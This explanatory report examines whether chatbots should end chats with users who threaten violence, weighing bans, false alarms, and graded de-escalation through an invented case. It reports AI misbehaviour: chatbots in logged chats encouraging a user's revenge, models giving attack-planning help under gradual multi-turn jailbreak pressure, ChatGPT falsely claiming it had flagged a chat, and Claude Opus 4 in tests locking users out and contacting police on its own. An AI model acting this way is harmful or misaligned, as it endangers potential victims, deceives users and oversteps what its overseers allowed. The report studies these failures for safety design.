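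Mitts has since studied organizations as well as individuals. Her 2025 book covers 114 militant and hate groups on 67 platforms. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) writes in a review, *Whack-a-Mole No More*, that the book argues groups look for the best combination of loose rules and a large audience. In an interview with Wang (2025), *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, Mitts explained that groups organize on small, permissive sites and keep milder material on the big ones. A group banned from a big site may therefore lose access to potential recruits but still have a place to organize.

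### How often banned users come back

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many banned users return under another name. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each a banned account and a later one by the same person. This count doesn't show what share of banned users return, and it can't include anyone Wikipedia never caught.

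Many returning users were recognizable because they chose a similar username, edited the same pages or wrote in the same style. Software that looked for these similarities was very good at linking a new account to the right banned one. It was less good at predicting who would come back. Given one future evader and one other banned user, it picked out the evader about 78% of the time. OpenAI could search for similar traces in its own chats, although it missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. The method works best on people who behave just as they did before, and it would probably miss someone who returned with a new email address and asked only innocent-looking questions.

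Figures on how many people move to other platforms are also incomplete. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate users whose exact usernames also appeared on Voat, a count that leaves out everyone who picked a new name. *No Easy Way Out* cites an estimate that about half of Voat's QAnon users moved to another site when Voat shut down. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data on past bans, still links people across Reddit and Voat by username, so it has the same gap. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) tracks talk about migrating, which can't show whether any particular person moved.

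### Violence offline

None of these studies measures whether banned people went on to hurt anyone. They measure posts, slurs, followers and toxicity. A toxicity score is a poor substitute for a judgment about danger, because a string of insults might score higher than a calm message giving the date of an attack. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the connection between such measures and real-world harm is "still fuzzy."

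It would be hard to do better with the same methods, because researchers usually have usernames rather than legal names and so can't check police records. Attacks are also rare. If one banned user in 1,000 would attack somebody (an invented figure), the expected number of attackers among Mitts's 745 people would be less than one. If a ban doubled the risk, the number would still be only one or two, and researchers couldn't detect that difference in a study of that size.

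Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite research linking online hate speech to hate crimes. In that research, hateful posts contribute to violence by spreading extreme opinions. This doesn't show how a ban affects the behavior of the person banned. A ban that shrinks an extremist's audience could prevent attacks by his readers, even if he becomes more dangerous.

### A chatbot user has no audience

Pavel has no readers on ChatGPT, so if OpenAI bans him, he doesn't lose 7,000 followers and the ban doesn't scatter any casual members. Thomas and Wahedi write that their findings apply best to networks where users can form a community, which a private chat doesn't let them do.

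| | Ban from a social network | Ban from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The person loses followers and possible recruits | Nobody else was reading |
| Other people's influence | The person may lose friends who egged them on, or who objected | The person loses only the chatbot's replies |
| Cost of moving | Rebuilding a network, usually on a smaller site | Opening another account and losing old chats |
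| Visibility afterward | Others can often read what the person posts next | Only the new provider can read it, if there is one |

The main benefit in the research therefore probably doesn't carry over. Pavel would lose a tool, but he could replace it within minutes by opening a rival chatbot, which would work just as well even if nobody he knew had ever used it. With more effort, he could download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no company would see a threat. This is inferred from how the services work, not from data on what banned chatbot users do. Some won't bother to move, and someone who treats ChatGPT as a companion may care a lot about losing its memory of him. But if chatbot users resemble the forum members, the casually angry will give up, and most of them were harmless anyway.

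The harm may not fully carry over to chatbots either. Mitts didn't test why suspended users posted more hate. If the cause was the people they met on Gab, a move to another chatbot is less worrying because Pavel wouldn't meet extremists there, although he might find a chatbot that agrees with him more readily. If the cause was resentment at the suspension, Pavel could feel just as resentful after losing a private account.

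The Reddit closures are closer to ending a chat than to banning a user, because Reddit closed communities but let their members stay on the site. Di Lizia and Shevchenko also describe a Facebook study of posts that fell just above or just below the threshold for moderation. Users whose posts Facebook acted on broke its rules less often for a while. This gives some support to the idea that a firm stop can teach people what isn't allowed. But Ali and colleagues cite a survey of Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which 37% didn't know why and 29% expressed resentment. Closing a chat without explanation could easily have the same effect.

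Mitts suggests that platforms should coordinate so that people can't move to the one with the weakest rules. Chatbot companies could likewise warn each other about users they have banned for planning violence. That would make it harder for Pavel to start again with a rival, but it wouldn't stop him from using a model on his own computer. It would also make mistakes more harmful, because a novelist whom one company wrongly judged dangerous could lose access to every major chatbot at once.

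## Whether chatbots can recognise a real threat and calm it

To warn each other about dangerous users, chatbot companies would first have to identify them. Closing a chat, calling the police and talking someone down all depend on the same judgment, and to talk someone down the chatbot must also write something that helps. In tests since late 2025, many chatbots have failed to refuse, and fewer have tried to discourage the user than have refused. Some newer models do much better. But finding the very small number of serious threats among the messages of a billion people would be hard even for an excellent detector.

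### How chatbots replied to violent thoughts

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. An AI model labeled the messages, and two of the researchers read all 133 that it had marked as expressing violent thoughts about other people. They agreed with 82 of those labels.

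Within the next three messages, the chatbot encouraged the violence or helped with it in 33.3% of cases, or about 27 of the 82. It discouraged violence in 16.7% and validated the user's feelings in 59.6%, sometimes alongside one of the other responses. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

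The figure of one in three is less reliable than it looks. The paper gives it twice but elsewhere gives 17%, which may be a mistake, since 17% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. Software labeled the chatbot's replies, and the researchers checked only some of the labels. In a sample of ten replies labeled as encouraging violence, a majority of human raters agreed with the label on only three. If the labels were equally inaccurate for the replies to these 82 messages, the true rate would be nearer one in ten. The label for discouraging violence was just as inaccurate in the same check, so that rate may be too high as well.

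The sample can't show how often chatbots behave like this in general. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, many of them came from a support group, and all of them showed signs of delusional thinking. Only two of the 19 wrote more than four messages with violent thoughts, so a couple of very disturbed relationships may account for much of the result. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. The researchers couldn't tell which model had replied to nine participants.

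The same chatbots did better when users mentioned suicide. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases and encouraged self-harm in 9.9%. Companies had spent longer working on responses to suicide, which may explain part of the difference.

Threat assessment professionals told Mother Jones (2026) about high-risk cases in which a chatbot's flattery and tactical advice had fed a user's delusions and sped up the planning of an attack. In each case, someone intervened before any violence. These professionals see only people who have already alarmed someone, so they would rarely meet a user whom a chatbot had talked out of an attack.

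### Refusing and discouraging

A chatbot can refuse a violent request without trying to change the user's mind. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, measured refusals and attempts to discourage violence separately in a test with CNN that it published in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios. They hinted at a violent motive and then asked for practical help.

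On average, the ten chatbots helped about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* explains that a reply counted as discouragement only if it recognized the violent intent and warned the user about safety, morality or the law. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude (68%) and Snapchat's My AI (54%) refused in more than half of cases.

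Claude did this in 76% of its replies. If each chatbot counted equally in the 12% average, the other nine averaged about 5%. My AI refused more than half the time, but its refusals were short. According to a passage of the report quoted by MEXC, they ended the line of inquiry without explaining why or offering help. CTech lists My AI with Meta AI and Replika among the chatbots that offered no meaningful discouragement.

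Chatbots can also warn a user without refusing to help. Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so at least 8% of its replies must have contained a warning without counting as a refusal. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a worse example, in which Microsoft's Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful but then gave detailed advice, which a user could follow while ignoring the warning.

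OpenAI and Google both said they had introduced new models since the test, which is a fair objection because a chatbot from late 2025 is now badly out of date. Gizmodo also considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigor. The researchers' messages were much more obvious than a careful planner's would be. Since no real person was angry, the test also couldn't show whether Claude's warnings would have calmed anyone.

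### Tests of newer models

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy tested four chatbots more persistently in an audit published in June 2026. An AI model played the user, starting with a harmless question and moving step by step toward harmful content. A second model scored each answer on whether the chatbot had refused and, if not, how convincing and specific the answer was. The topics came from the Canadian bill on online harms and included inciting violence, as well as hatred, bullying and self-harm.

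The attacks succeeded in 67% of attempts on the Gemini app, 38% on the ChatGPT app and 5% on the Meta AI app. They succeeded in 2% of attempts on a small Claude model, which the Centre reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to AI models. Meta AI had been one of the worst performers in the CCDH test half a year earlier. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Those steps may have worked, but the chatbots were asked for different things in the two tests.

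Meta AI did well because a filter blocked harmful requests before the model could reply. The filter is a good way to prevent operational help, but it can't start a conversation with an angry person about what happened. The Centre's ranking is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot would be best at calming Pavel.

The audit also mentions research that may explain why some chatbots refuse and then give in. Safety training mainly shapes the opening words of a reply, such as "I can't help with that", and its effect can wear off as a user keeps pushing.

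Tests from this autumn suggest the problem persists. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism got seriously dangerous answers from AI models. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) covers a test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

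The best test of newer models in long emotional conversations is about suicide. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between simulated suicidal users and deployed chatbots. An AI judge counted instances of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or playing down the user's distress. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 instances per conversation and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, compared with 12 for Grok 4.3 and about 15 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

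A company can build a chatbot that behaves much better than its rivals in a long crisis conversation. But 46.7% of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.3% of those with GPT-5.5 still contained at least one harmful reply. The companion apps also behaved worse when the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, which is when mistakes matter most. The results may not be the same for Pavel, who wants the chatbot to agree that his brother-in-law deserves to be hurt.

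In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested how four AI models, including GPT-5, replied to simulated users in scenarios covering six subjects, one of which was homicide. Another AI model wrote the 2,160 scenarios as variations on 18 real cases, three of them involving homicide. In one scenario, a teenager quarrels with caregivers over screen time and moves from venting to talking about removing "obstacles." An AI judge decided that 37% of the replies it rated made further harm more likely and 53% made it less likely. These figures cover all six subjects, so the rates for homicide may differ.

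The simulated users' messages followed a pattern in which the crisis worsened in stages, so the study tests individual replies and can't show whether a good one would have calmed a real person. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, which can determine whether a reply such as "That sounds like a good idea" is harmless or terrible.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a new benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation that is closer to Pavel's case. It tested 11 chatbots on the risk of radicalizing someone who comes to them with a grievance. Such a test can identify a chatbot that makes the grievance worse, but showing that a chatbot reduces it would require testing with real people.

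### Why a real threat is hard to recognize

A real threat may become clear only across several chats. Pavel might write on Tuesday that his brother-in-law ruined his life, then open a new chat on Friday and ask how long the drive to the workshop takes.

According to OpenAI's May 2026 post on this problem, psychiatrists and psychologists, some with forensic experience, advised the company on when to write a safety summary, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance. That score is impressive, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails to write a summary when it should.

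OpenAI also doesn't say in the post how often harmless users get a summary. It tested whether the summaries made everyday conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference either way. That is reassuring for most people, but the test didn't measure the false-positive rate. A novelist, for example, might not notice that ChatGPT had become slightly more cautious until it ended her chat.

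Fiction and fascination are also easy to mistake for planning. Moore and colleagues instructed their software to ignore stories, video games, roleplay and metaphors, rewrote the instructions several times, and counted only the highest-confidence results. Even so, 51 of the 133 messages it flagged as violent turned out not to express violent thoughts. That is a small share of the 391,562 messages, but at the same rate a billion messages would produce about 130,000 false alarms. Ordinary users would probably set off fewer, since these 19 people wrote some very strange messages.

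Thousands of people have chatted with characters modeled on real murderers and school shooters, mostly on Character.AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, warns against exaggerating the danger, because many of these people may just be curious. Their chats would worry almost any reviewer, but very few of the users are likely to hurt anyone.

But a conversation that starts as fiction can become serious. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and ended up in love with one of the characters. Someone who starts a revenge story about his boss could also come to mean it, and the change may not be obvious in any single message.

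Many dangerous people never state their intent. Software that flags their practical questions instead will also flag a huge number of people who ask them for innocent reasons.

### A thousand dangerous people among a billion users

The number of false alarms depends on both how rare real threats are and how good the software is. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has one billion users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, means to hurt someone this year. An earlier example assumed that ten in 1,000 people who type a threat mean it, but a detector has to screen every user, including those who never type a threat.

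The software flags 900 of the 1,000 people who mean their threats (90%) and only 0.1% of everyone else, but that 0.1% is about a million harmless people. A human reviewer then reads every flagged case, recognizes 90% of the real threats and wrongly forwards only 1% of the other cases.

| | People who mean it | Harmless people | Share who mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 0.0001% |
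| After the software | 900 | About 1 million | 0.09% |
| After the reviewer | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |

The software and the reviewer are both probably better than anything that exists, but about 12 of every 13 people who remain at the end are harmless. Together they also missed 190 dangerous people.

This calculation assumes that the software and the reviewer make independent errors, so the reviewer is no more likely to flag a harmless person because the software did. That is optimistic, because both could mistake a realistic murder scene for a threat, and both could miss someone who plans quietly. If the reviewer also flagged 10% of the harmless people the software had flagged, 100,000 of them would remain, and the share of the remaining people who mean their threats would fall to 0.8%.

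The starting figure matters just as much. If one user in 100,000 meant it, the same software and reviewer would end up with 8,100 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final group would be dangerous. Nobody knows the real figure. GNET says that confirmed cases of extremists using AI to plan attacks are becoming more common, but it knows of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot helped someone radicalize himself toward political violence, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Most violence isn't political, though, and an attacker's chats may never come to light.

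If a reviewer needed five minutes for each case, a million cases would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 50 people. A large company could afford that, but it would need reviewers working nights and weekends, and five minutes is little time to understand a three-week conversation. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter would come to about 800 a year, so its investigators must either refer a much smaller share of cases than this hypothetical reviewer would or start with far fewer cases.

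### What false alarms mean for each response

If the software closed chats automatically, it would cut off about a million harmless people to reach 900 dangerous ones. Anyone can start another chat, so most of the harmless people would lose very little, and the closure would barely hinder the 900.

Banning users after human review would remove about 10,000 harmless people and 810 dangerous ones, some of whom would open new accounts under another name within an hour. About 12 wrongful bans for each correct one is hard to defend unless bans prevent violence. A company could improve the ratio by banning only people with a clear plan, but it would then miss more of the 810.

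Reporting users to the police is more complicated, because one correct report might save a life. Suppose that one in ten of the 810 would otherwise kill somebody and that the police prevent half of those killings. Reporting everyone would then save about 40 lives. If one police visit in 5,000 ended in a death, the visits would cause about two deaths. For every life saved, police would also visit about 250 harmless people. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worth it, and knowing that most reports are mistaken isn't enough to settle the question.

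The conclusion changes if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the software. With 100,000 harmless people in the final group, the police would still save about 40 lives, but about 20 people would die during the visits. That would be a terrible policy. A company therefore needs to know what the police found after its earlier reports before it sends many more.

Continuing to talk is the only response mild enough to use on everyone the software flags. If ChatGPT asks a million harmless people what happened, most of them lose a few seconds, and their answers may show that they were joking or writing a story. This is a strong reason to start with conversation when the evidence is weak. But talking doesn't protect anyone from the 900 dangerous users unless it makes them less likely to hurt someone or leads somebody to act, and people could die if the chatbot encourages even a few of them.

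### Whether a chatbot can change a hostile mind

AI models can change some entrenched beliefs. The best-known study is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI model then answered each person's reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

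This is surprising because psychologists had often assumed that evidence could hardly change such beliefs. It suggests that a chatbot might help a user whose grievance rests on a factual mistake. If Pavel wrongly thought that his brother-in-law had forged a signature, a chatbot might persuade him that another explanation was more likely.

But changing a belief doesn't necessarily prevent violence. Pavel may accept that nobody forged anything and still hate his brother-in-law. He may also go on believing that his brother-in-law robbed him and never attack him, since most people with a grievance don't become violent. The experiments didn't measure violence, and their participants had calmly agreed to discuss their views for research, whereas a drunk man on his way to his car may not read three rounds of evidence.

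Evidence is also least likely to persuade the users who most alarmed Moore and colleagues. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change when evidence contradicts it. The user who thought an AI company had killed his girlfriend needed medical care more than a better argument, though a chatbot could at least have avoided agreeing with him.

Reducing anger may be more useful than winning an argument. In Li and Shih's workplace experiment, people were less angry after a short conversation with a chatbot, but the experiment had no group that simply waited. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than a waiting list did. They also cite work suggesting that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients. A chatbot that listens carefully might help in the same way, but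 those patients were probably talking to a clinician who knew them.

Users also influence the chatbot as it tries to influence them. Moore and colleagues describe research in which AI models answered a moral dilemma differently after ten rounds of discussion. The Centre's audit cites a study of about 17,000 conversations in which companion chatbots played along with most sexual or violent messages instead of de-escalating. After three weeks of talking with Pavel, a chatbot might be more likely to take his side than it was on the first night.

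A company could test whether talking prevents violence by randomly assigning flagged users to a closed chat or a calming conversation and following them for a year. It would have to call the police about imminent threats in both groups. Suppose that, even with those calls, 10% of users who mean their threats attack someone after a closed chat, and 5% do after a calming conversation. Researchers would need about 870 users who mean their threats to have a good chance of detecting that difference, more than the 810 the imaginary reviewer found in a year. They would also need to know who had attacked someone, which a chatbot company usually can't find out.

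## What an AI system could do instead of ending contact

Nobody has shown that a calming conversation prevents attacks, so a company that keeps a threatening user in the chat is acting on partial evidence. It can still choose a response that does little harm if the user was only angry and brings in a human if they meant the threat. Published designs cover part of such a response. The rest is inferred from what crisis lines, negotiators and threat assessors do, and nobody has tested the full response.

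### Published rules for harm to others

The most detailed public rules come from Sword Health, a digital health company. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that works alongside an ordinary chatbot. A small model reads each new message with the conversation so far and labels the message safe, self-harm or harm to others. A larger model checks the flagged messages and dismisses figures of speech, academic questions and stories about the past that give no sign of current danger. If it confirms the danger, the software adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies. The instructions stay in force for the following turns so that the chatbot doesn't restart the routine with every message.

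When a user may harm someone else, the chatbot should calmly acknowledge what the user has disclosed. If the danger is unclear, it should ask about current or future risk without probing for names, places or timelines. Once the danger is confirmed, it should offer crisis resources and advice on calming down, and direct the user to emergency services if an attack is imminent.

The self-harm rules call for continuing the dialogue "rather than terminating the interaction." The harm-to-others rules include no such instruction. Staying in contact is consistent with them because de-escalation requires a conversation, but that is an inference.

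Areias and colleagues tested the layer on 662 simulated conversations in which an AI model played the user. Five psychologists judged the replies without knowing whether the layer was on. The researchers estimate that it raised the chance of a proper response from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, and from 28% to 88% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. These figures combine self-harm with harm to others. Nearly all of the researchers work for Sword Health. The test shows that a chatbot can follow a protocol psychologists approve of, but it didn't measure whether this makes real users less likely to harm someone.

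The layer caught 92% of the conversations about harming others but only 58% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist had labeled that way. It flagged about 15% of the safe conversations. It never flagged a safe conversation for self-harm, so all of those false alarms must have been for harm to others.

Suppose again that 1,000 people type something violent and ten of them mean it. At these rates the layer would flag about nine of the ten and roughly 150 of the others. These flags would be a terrible basis for banning people, but they are good enough for asking one more question. The case for a graded response is largely that a company can use weak evidence for a mild step and save the severe steps for strong evidence.

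Stopping a chatbot from refusing isn't enough to make its conversations good. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In two of the models, they suppressed an internal pattern that helps produce refusals. Those two then engaged more often, but their replies weren't reliably safer and sometimes got worse. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. An AI model scored the replies and the posts weren't about violence, but a company that only switched off automatic chat closures could easily have the same problem.

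### Six steps and where they come from

The example wording in this table is invented, and the last column separates published designs from inference.

| Step | What the chatbot could write | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse operational help | "I won't help you hurt him." | OpenAI's published policy |
| Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the grievance | "Losing the workshop has clearly hit you hard." | Areias and colleagues for acknowledging; negotiators for not taking sides |
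| Ask directly about intent | "Are you thinking of actually hurting him?" | Crisis-line practice; Areias and colleagues when the risk is unclear |
| Encourage distance from the target and from weapons | "Could you stay in tonight and leave your car keys with a neighbor?" | Inference from crisis-line safety plans |
| Offer a human helper | "Would you talk to someone on a crisis line now?" | Areias and colleagues for giving a number; a live connection is inference |
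| Send the case for review | Nothing, unless the user asks | OpenAI's published process; the signs suggested below are inference |

The refusal applies throughout, but the other steps can change order. For example, a man who writes that he is already outside his brother-in-law's door needs an emergency number before the chatbot asks how he feels.

Crisis counselors want the target's name and location, but Areias and colleagues at Sword Health rule out such questions. Their rule makes sense for a chatbot that can't send help, because it couldn't use the answers. It makes much less sense for a company with reviewers on duty who could pass a name on to the police. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to ask about the user's intent and whether the user is near the target now, and to leave everything else to a human.

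Cases could go to review at two speeds, depending on the warning signs. A case would go to a reviewer within minutes if the user states a decision to attack, makes any preparation, or is close to the target. If the user broods about the same person over several chats, in growing detail, the case would go into a slower queue that staff clear the same day, because many harmless people also show this kind of fixation. The Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's overstretched reviewers suggests that an urgent queue would fail without more reviewers.

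### One conversation with three endings

On the first evening, Pavel, the carpenter in the invented case, writes: "My brother-in-law stole the workshop from me. I could break his neck." The chatbot can't yet tell what he means, so it would reply the same way in every version of the story: "That sounds like a heavy loss. I won't help you hurt him, but we can talk about what happened. Do you mean you might really hurt him, or are you saying how angry you are?"

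**Pavel was venting.** "Of course I wouldn't," he answers. "He's my sister's husband." The chatbot writes, "Okay, thanks for clearing that up. Do you have anything in writing about who owns the workshop?" They spend the next half hour on a letter to a lawyer, and nobody needs to review the chat. Pavel could be lying, so the chatbot stays a little wary. If he later asked which nights his brother-in-law works alone, it would refuse and ask about his intent again.

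Ending the chat would make sense only if he kept returning to the same beating. The chatbot would first try to redirect him by saying, "You've described this fight several nights in a row, and going over it may be keeping you angry. I'm not going to continue with that part. We can work on the letter or stop for tonight." If two or three attempts failed and he showed no sign of acting soon, the chatbot could close the chat with an explanation and a crisis number. By then the software should also have put his chats in the slower review queue, because rehearsing the beating every night no longer looks much like venting.

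**Pavel is ambivalent.** "I don't know," he writes. "Some nights I think I'll do it." The chatbot replies, "Thank you for telling me. Are you at home now, and is he somewhere else?" Pavel says yes. "Then let's get you through tonight. What has stopped you so far?" He mentions his sister. "She's a good reason to wait. Could you stay in, stop drinking, and give your car keys to someone you trust?" He suggests his neighbor Tomas. "Could Tomas also take anything at home you've thought of using against him? And would you call a crisis line tonight and tell them what you told me?"

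A reviewer should read this chat the same evening. The chatbot should keep the chat open because Pavel is answering and has agreed to several things that make the night safer. If he swears at the chatbot or ignores a suggestion, it should try another. The chat can end once Pavel no longer needs it and either Tomas has arrived or a crisis worker has answered.

**Pavel states a plan.** "I mean it," he writes. "He's alone there on Friday, and I'm going." The software immediately marks the case as urgent. The chatbot writes, "I won't help with that. You haven't done anything yet, and you can still decide not to go. Is anyone with you?" If Pavel answers that he is leaving now, the reply should be short: "Please stay where you are. If you're driving, pull over before you read any more. Call the emergency number and tell them you're afraid you'll hurt someone."

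Danger alone doesn't justify closing this chat. A reviewer could close it when the police or a crisis worker has reached Pavel and the chatbot is getting in their way. The company should cut off the model immediately if it starts helping him prepare to harm someone. In either case, the company could replace the chatbot with a fixed screen that shows emergency numbers and a button for reaching a person, so that Pavel doesn't lose all contact.

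OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026) announces similar measures for a different kind of harm, which interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. When someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT will show a warning that explains the consequences, and OpenAI will remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that specialist support will stay available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. If OpenAI designed its pauses for violence the same way, Pavel could still reach help on Friday after losing his account on Tuesday. But staff would need to keep a copy of the conversation, since it might be the only record of the threat.

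### What the chatbot can honestly tell him

Pavel may ask, "Are you going to report me?" The system could truthfully answer, "I can't promise to keep this secret. People at the company may review chats like this one, and the company can contact the police if it thinks someone is in danger. I don't know whether anyone has read this chat."

The last sentence matters because a chatbot usually has no way of knowing. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian man whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion. ChatGPT had told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. In Pavel's case the same falsehood could be deadly. Tomas might go home because he believes the police are coming, or Pavel might hurry to the workshop to get there before them.

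Promising Pavel secrecy might persuade him to say more, but the promise would be false on any service whose staff read flagged chats. If officers then came to his door, he would be unlikely to tell a chatbot or a counselor anything again. Honesty will also lead some users to stop talking, but a company can limit this by choosing when the chatbot mentions review. The chatbot doesn't need to open with a warning about the police when someone complains about his boss, but it should mention review before it asks for details that could lead to a report, and whenever the user asks.

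The wording also has to be accurate for the service. A model that Pavel runs on his own computer has no reviewers, so telling him "people may review this chat" would be untrue.

### AI agents with tools

An AI agent can both cause and prevent more damage than a chatbot can. No published protocol seems to cover agents whose users threaten someone, so what follows is inference.

Suppose that on Monday Pavel asks an agent to find out which evenings his brother-in-law works late, so that he can collect some tools. On Wednesday Pavel writes that he is going to hurt his brother-in-law. The agent should stop the search, hold any related order it can still cancel, and send the brother-in-law no messages on Pavel's behalf, even ones that look friendly. It also has to stop any other agents it has given part of the work to. It can keep paying Pavel's electricity bill, since stopping that too would add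 to his troubles without protecting anyone.

The agent should tell Pavel what it has stopped doing. Pretending that the search had failed would be a lie, and he might run the search himself. Telling him shows him what set off the restriction, but he would probably have worked that out anyway.

The warning also has to last beyond the session, or Pavel can close the window and ask for the same search on Thursday. Areias and colleagues didn't model risk across repeated conversations, and OpenAI's safety summaries, which do carry warnings forward, were built for chats. An agent's note should record Pavel's words, the date and what the agent stopped, and every agent on his account should check it before acting. The note should expire after a while unless something new happens, and a person should be able to delete it. Otherwise, a novelist's agent could refuse to book her a train to the town where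 her murder story is set.

Many agents run inside another company's product, such as a shop's assistant or an employer's office software. The agent should alert this company, usually called the operator, because it may know who the user is and be able to freeze an order. But the operator could be a two-person business with nobody working at night, so the model's developer needs to get urgent alerts too. If the operator is Pavel's employer, he could lose his job over an alert about an angry remark, which is a good reason to send only cases that meet the standard for urgent review.

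### Whether an agent should contact the police or the victim itself

An agent that can send email or make calls could contact the police or the victim directly, without going through the company's staff. The best argument for allowing this is speed. Anthropic took more than three days to report the threat against its chief executive, whereas an agent could have called within a minute. The agent may also have access to the victim's number in the user's contacts, while a police dispatcher would have to look for it. Most people would blame a human assistant who read Pavel's message on Friday night and did nothing.

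But agents talk to far more people than any assistant does. In the earlier example of a billion users, the software flagged about a million harmless people along with 900 dangerous ones. If agents called the police about everyone they flagged, almost all of the calls would be false alarms. For half of the calls to be correct, agents would have to report fewer than one harmless user in a million, and no published test comes close to showing that they can.

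People would also abuse such a system. Someone who wanted armed police at an ex-girlfriend's house could log in as her and type a threat. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but they can check the account's history, call the police back and answer for the decision afterward.

Contacting the victim directly is riskier in some ways. The brother-in-law might not believe a message from software, or he might drive over to confront Pavel. In a violent relationship, a warning sent to a phone that the abuser checks could put the victim in more danger.

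Anthropic reported in May 2025 that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 often acted on its own to lock users out of systems or email the police and the press. It did so when it had the necessary tools, instructions to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing. In its later constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now.

That seems right for threats as well, if the company has a person available at all hours. The agent could prepare a report with the user's exact words, the reasons for concern and what it doesn't know, and a reviewer could send it within minutes. Without such a person, the argument against letting the agent make calls on its own is much weaker, because making it wait for a reviewer who isn't there protects nobody. The agent can also call for help when the user agrees to it, and it should call Tomas if Pavel asks it to.

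### Trusted contacts, parent alerts and crisis services

Telling someone close to the user is less drastic than calling the police. In April 2026, OpenAI was still preparing its trusted-contact feature. The feature is meant for the user's own wellbeing, so it is poorly suited to threats against others. Pavel, for example, might have named his sister as his contact. If she hears only that he seems to be struggling, she could invite him to dinner with her husband without knowing about the threat.

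A company that alerted a user's chosen contact when the user threatened someone would have to check that the contact isn't the person being threatened and doesn't live with that person. Letting users name two contacts would help.

Alerts to parents are more developed. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can get an email, text message or push notification if software and human reviewers detect acute distress. Parents can't read the chats, and the alert contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. By August 2026, OpenAI was also planning alerts about eating disorders, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). At the end of October, OpenAI's alerts about violence covered banned accounts but not yet paused ones.

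Alerts to parents don't always work. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported such failures in October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, described tests in which Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that promised guardrails weren't working. If alerts about suicide can fail after a year of use, a company shouldn't rely on newer alerts about violence as its only safeguard. The alerts also miss every teenager whose parents haven't linked an account.

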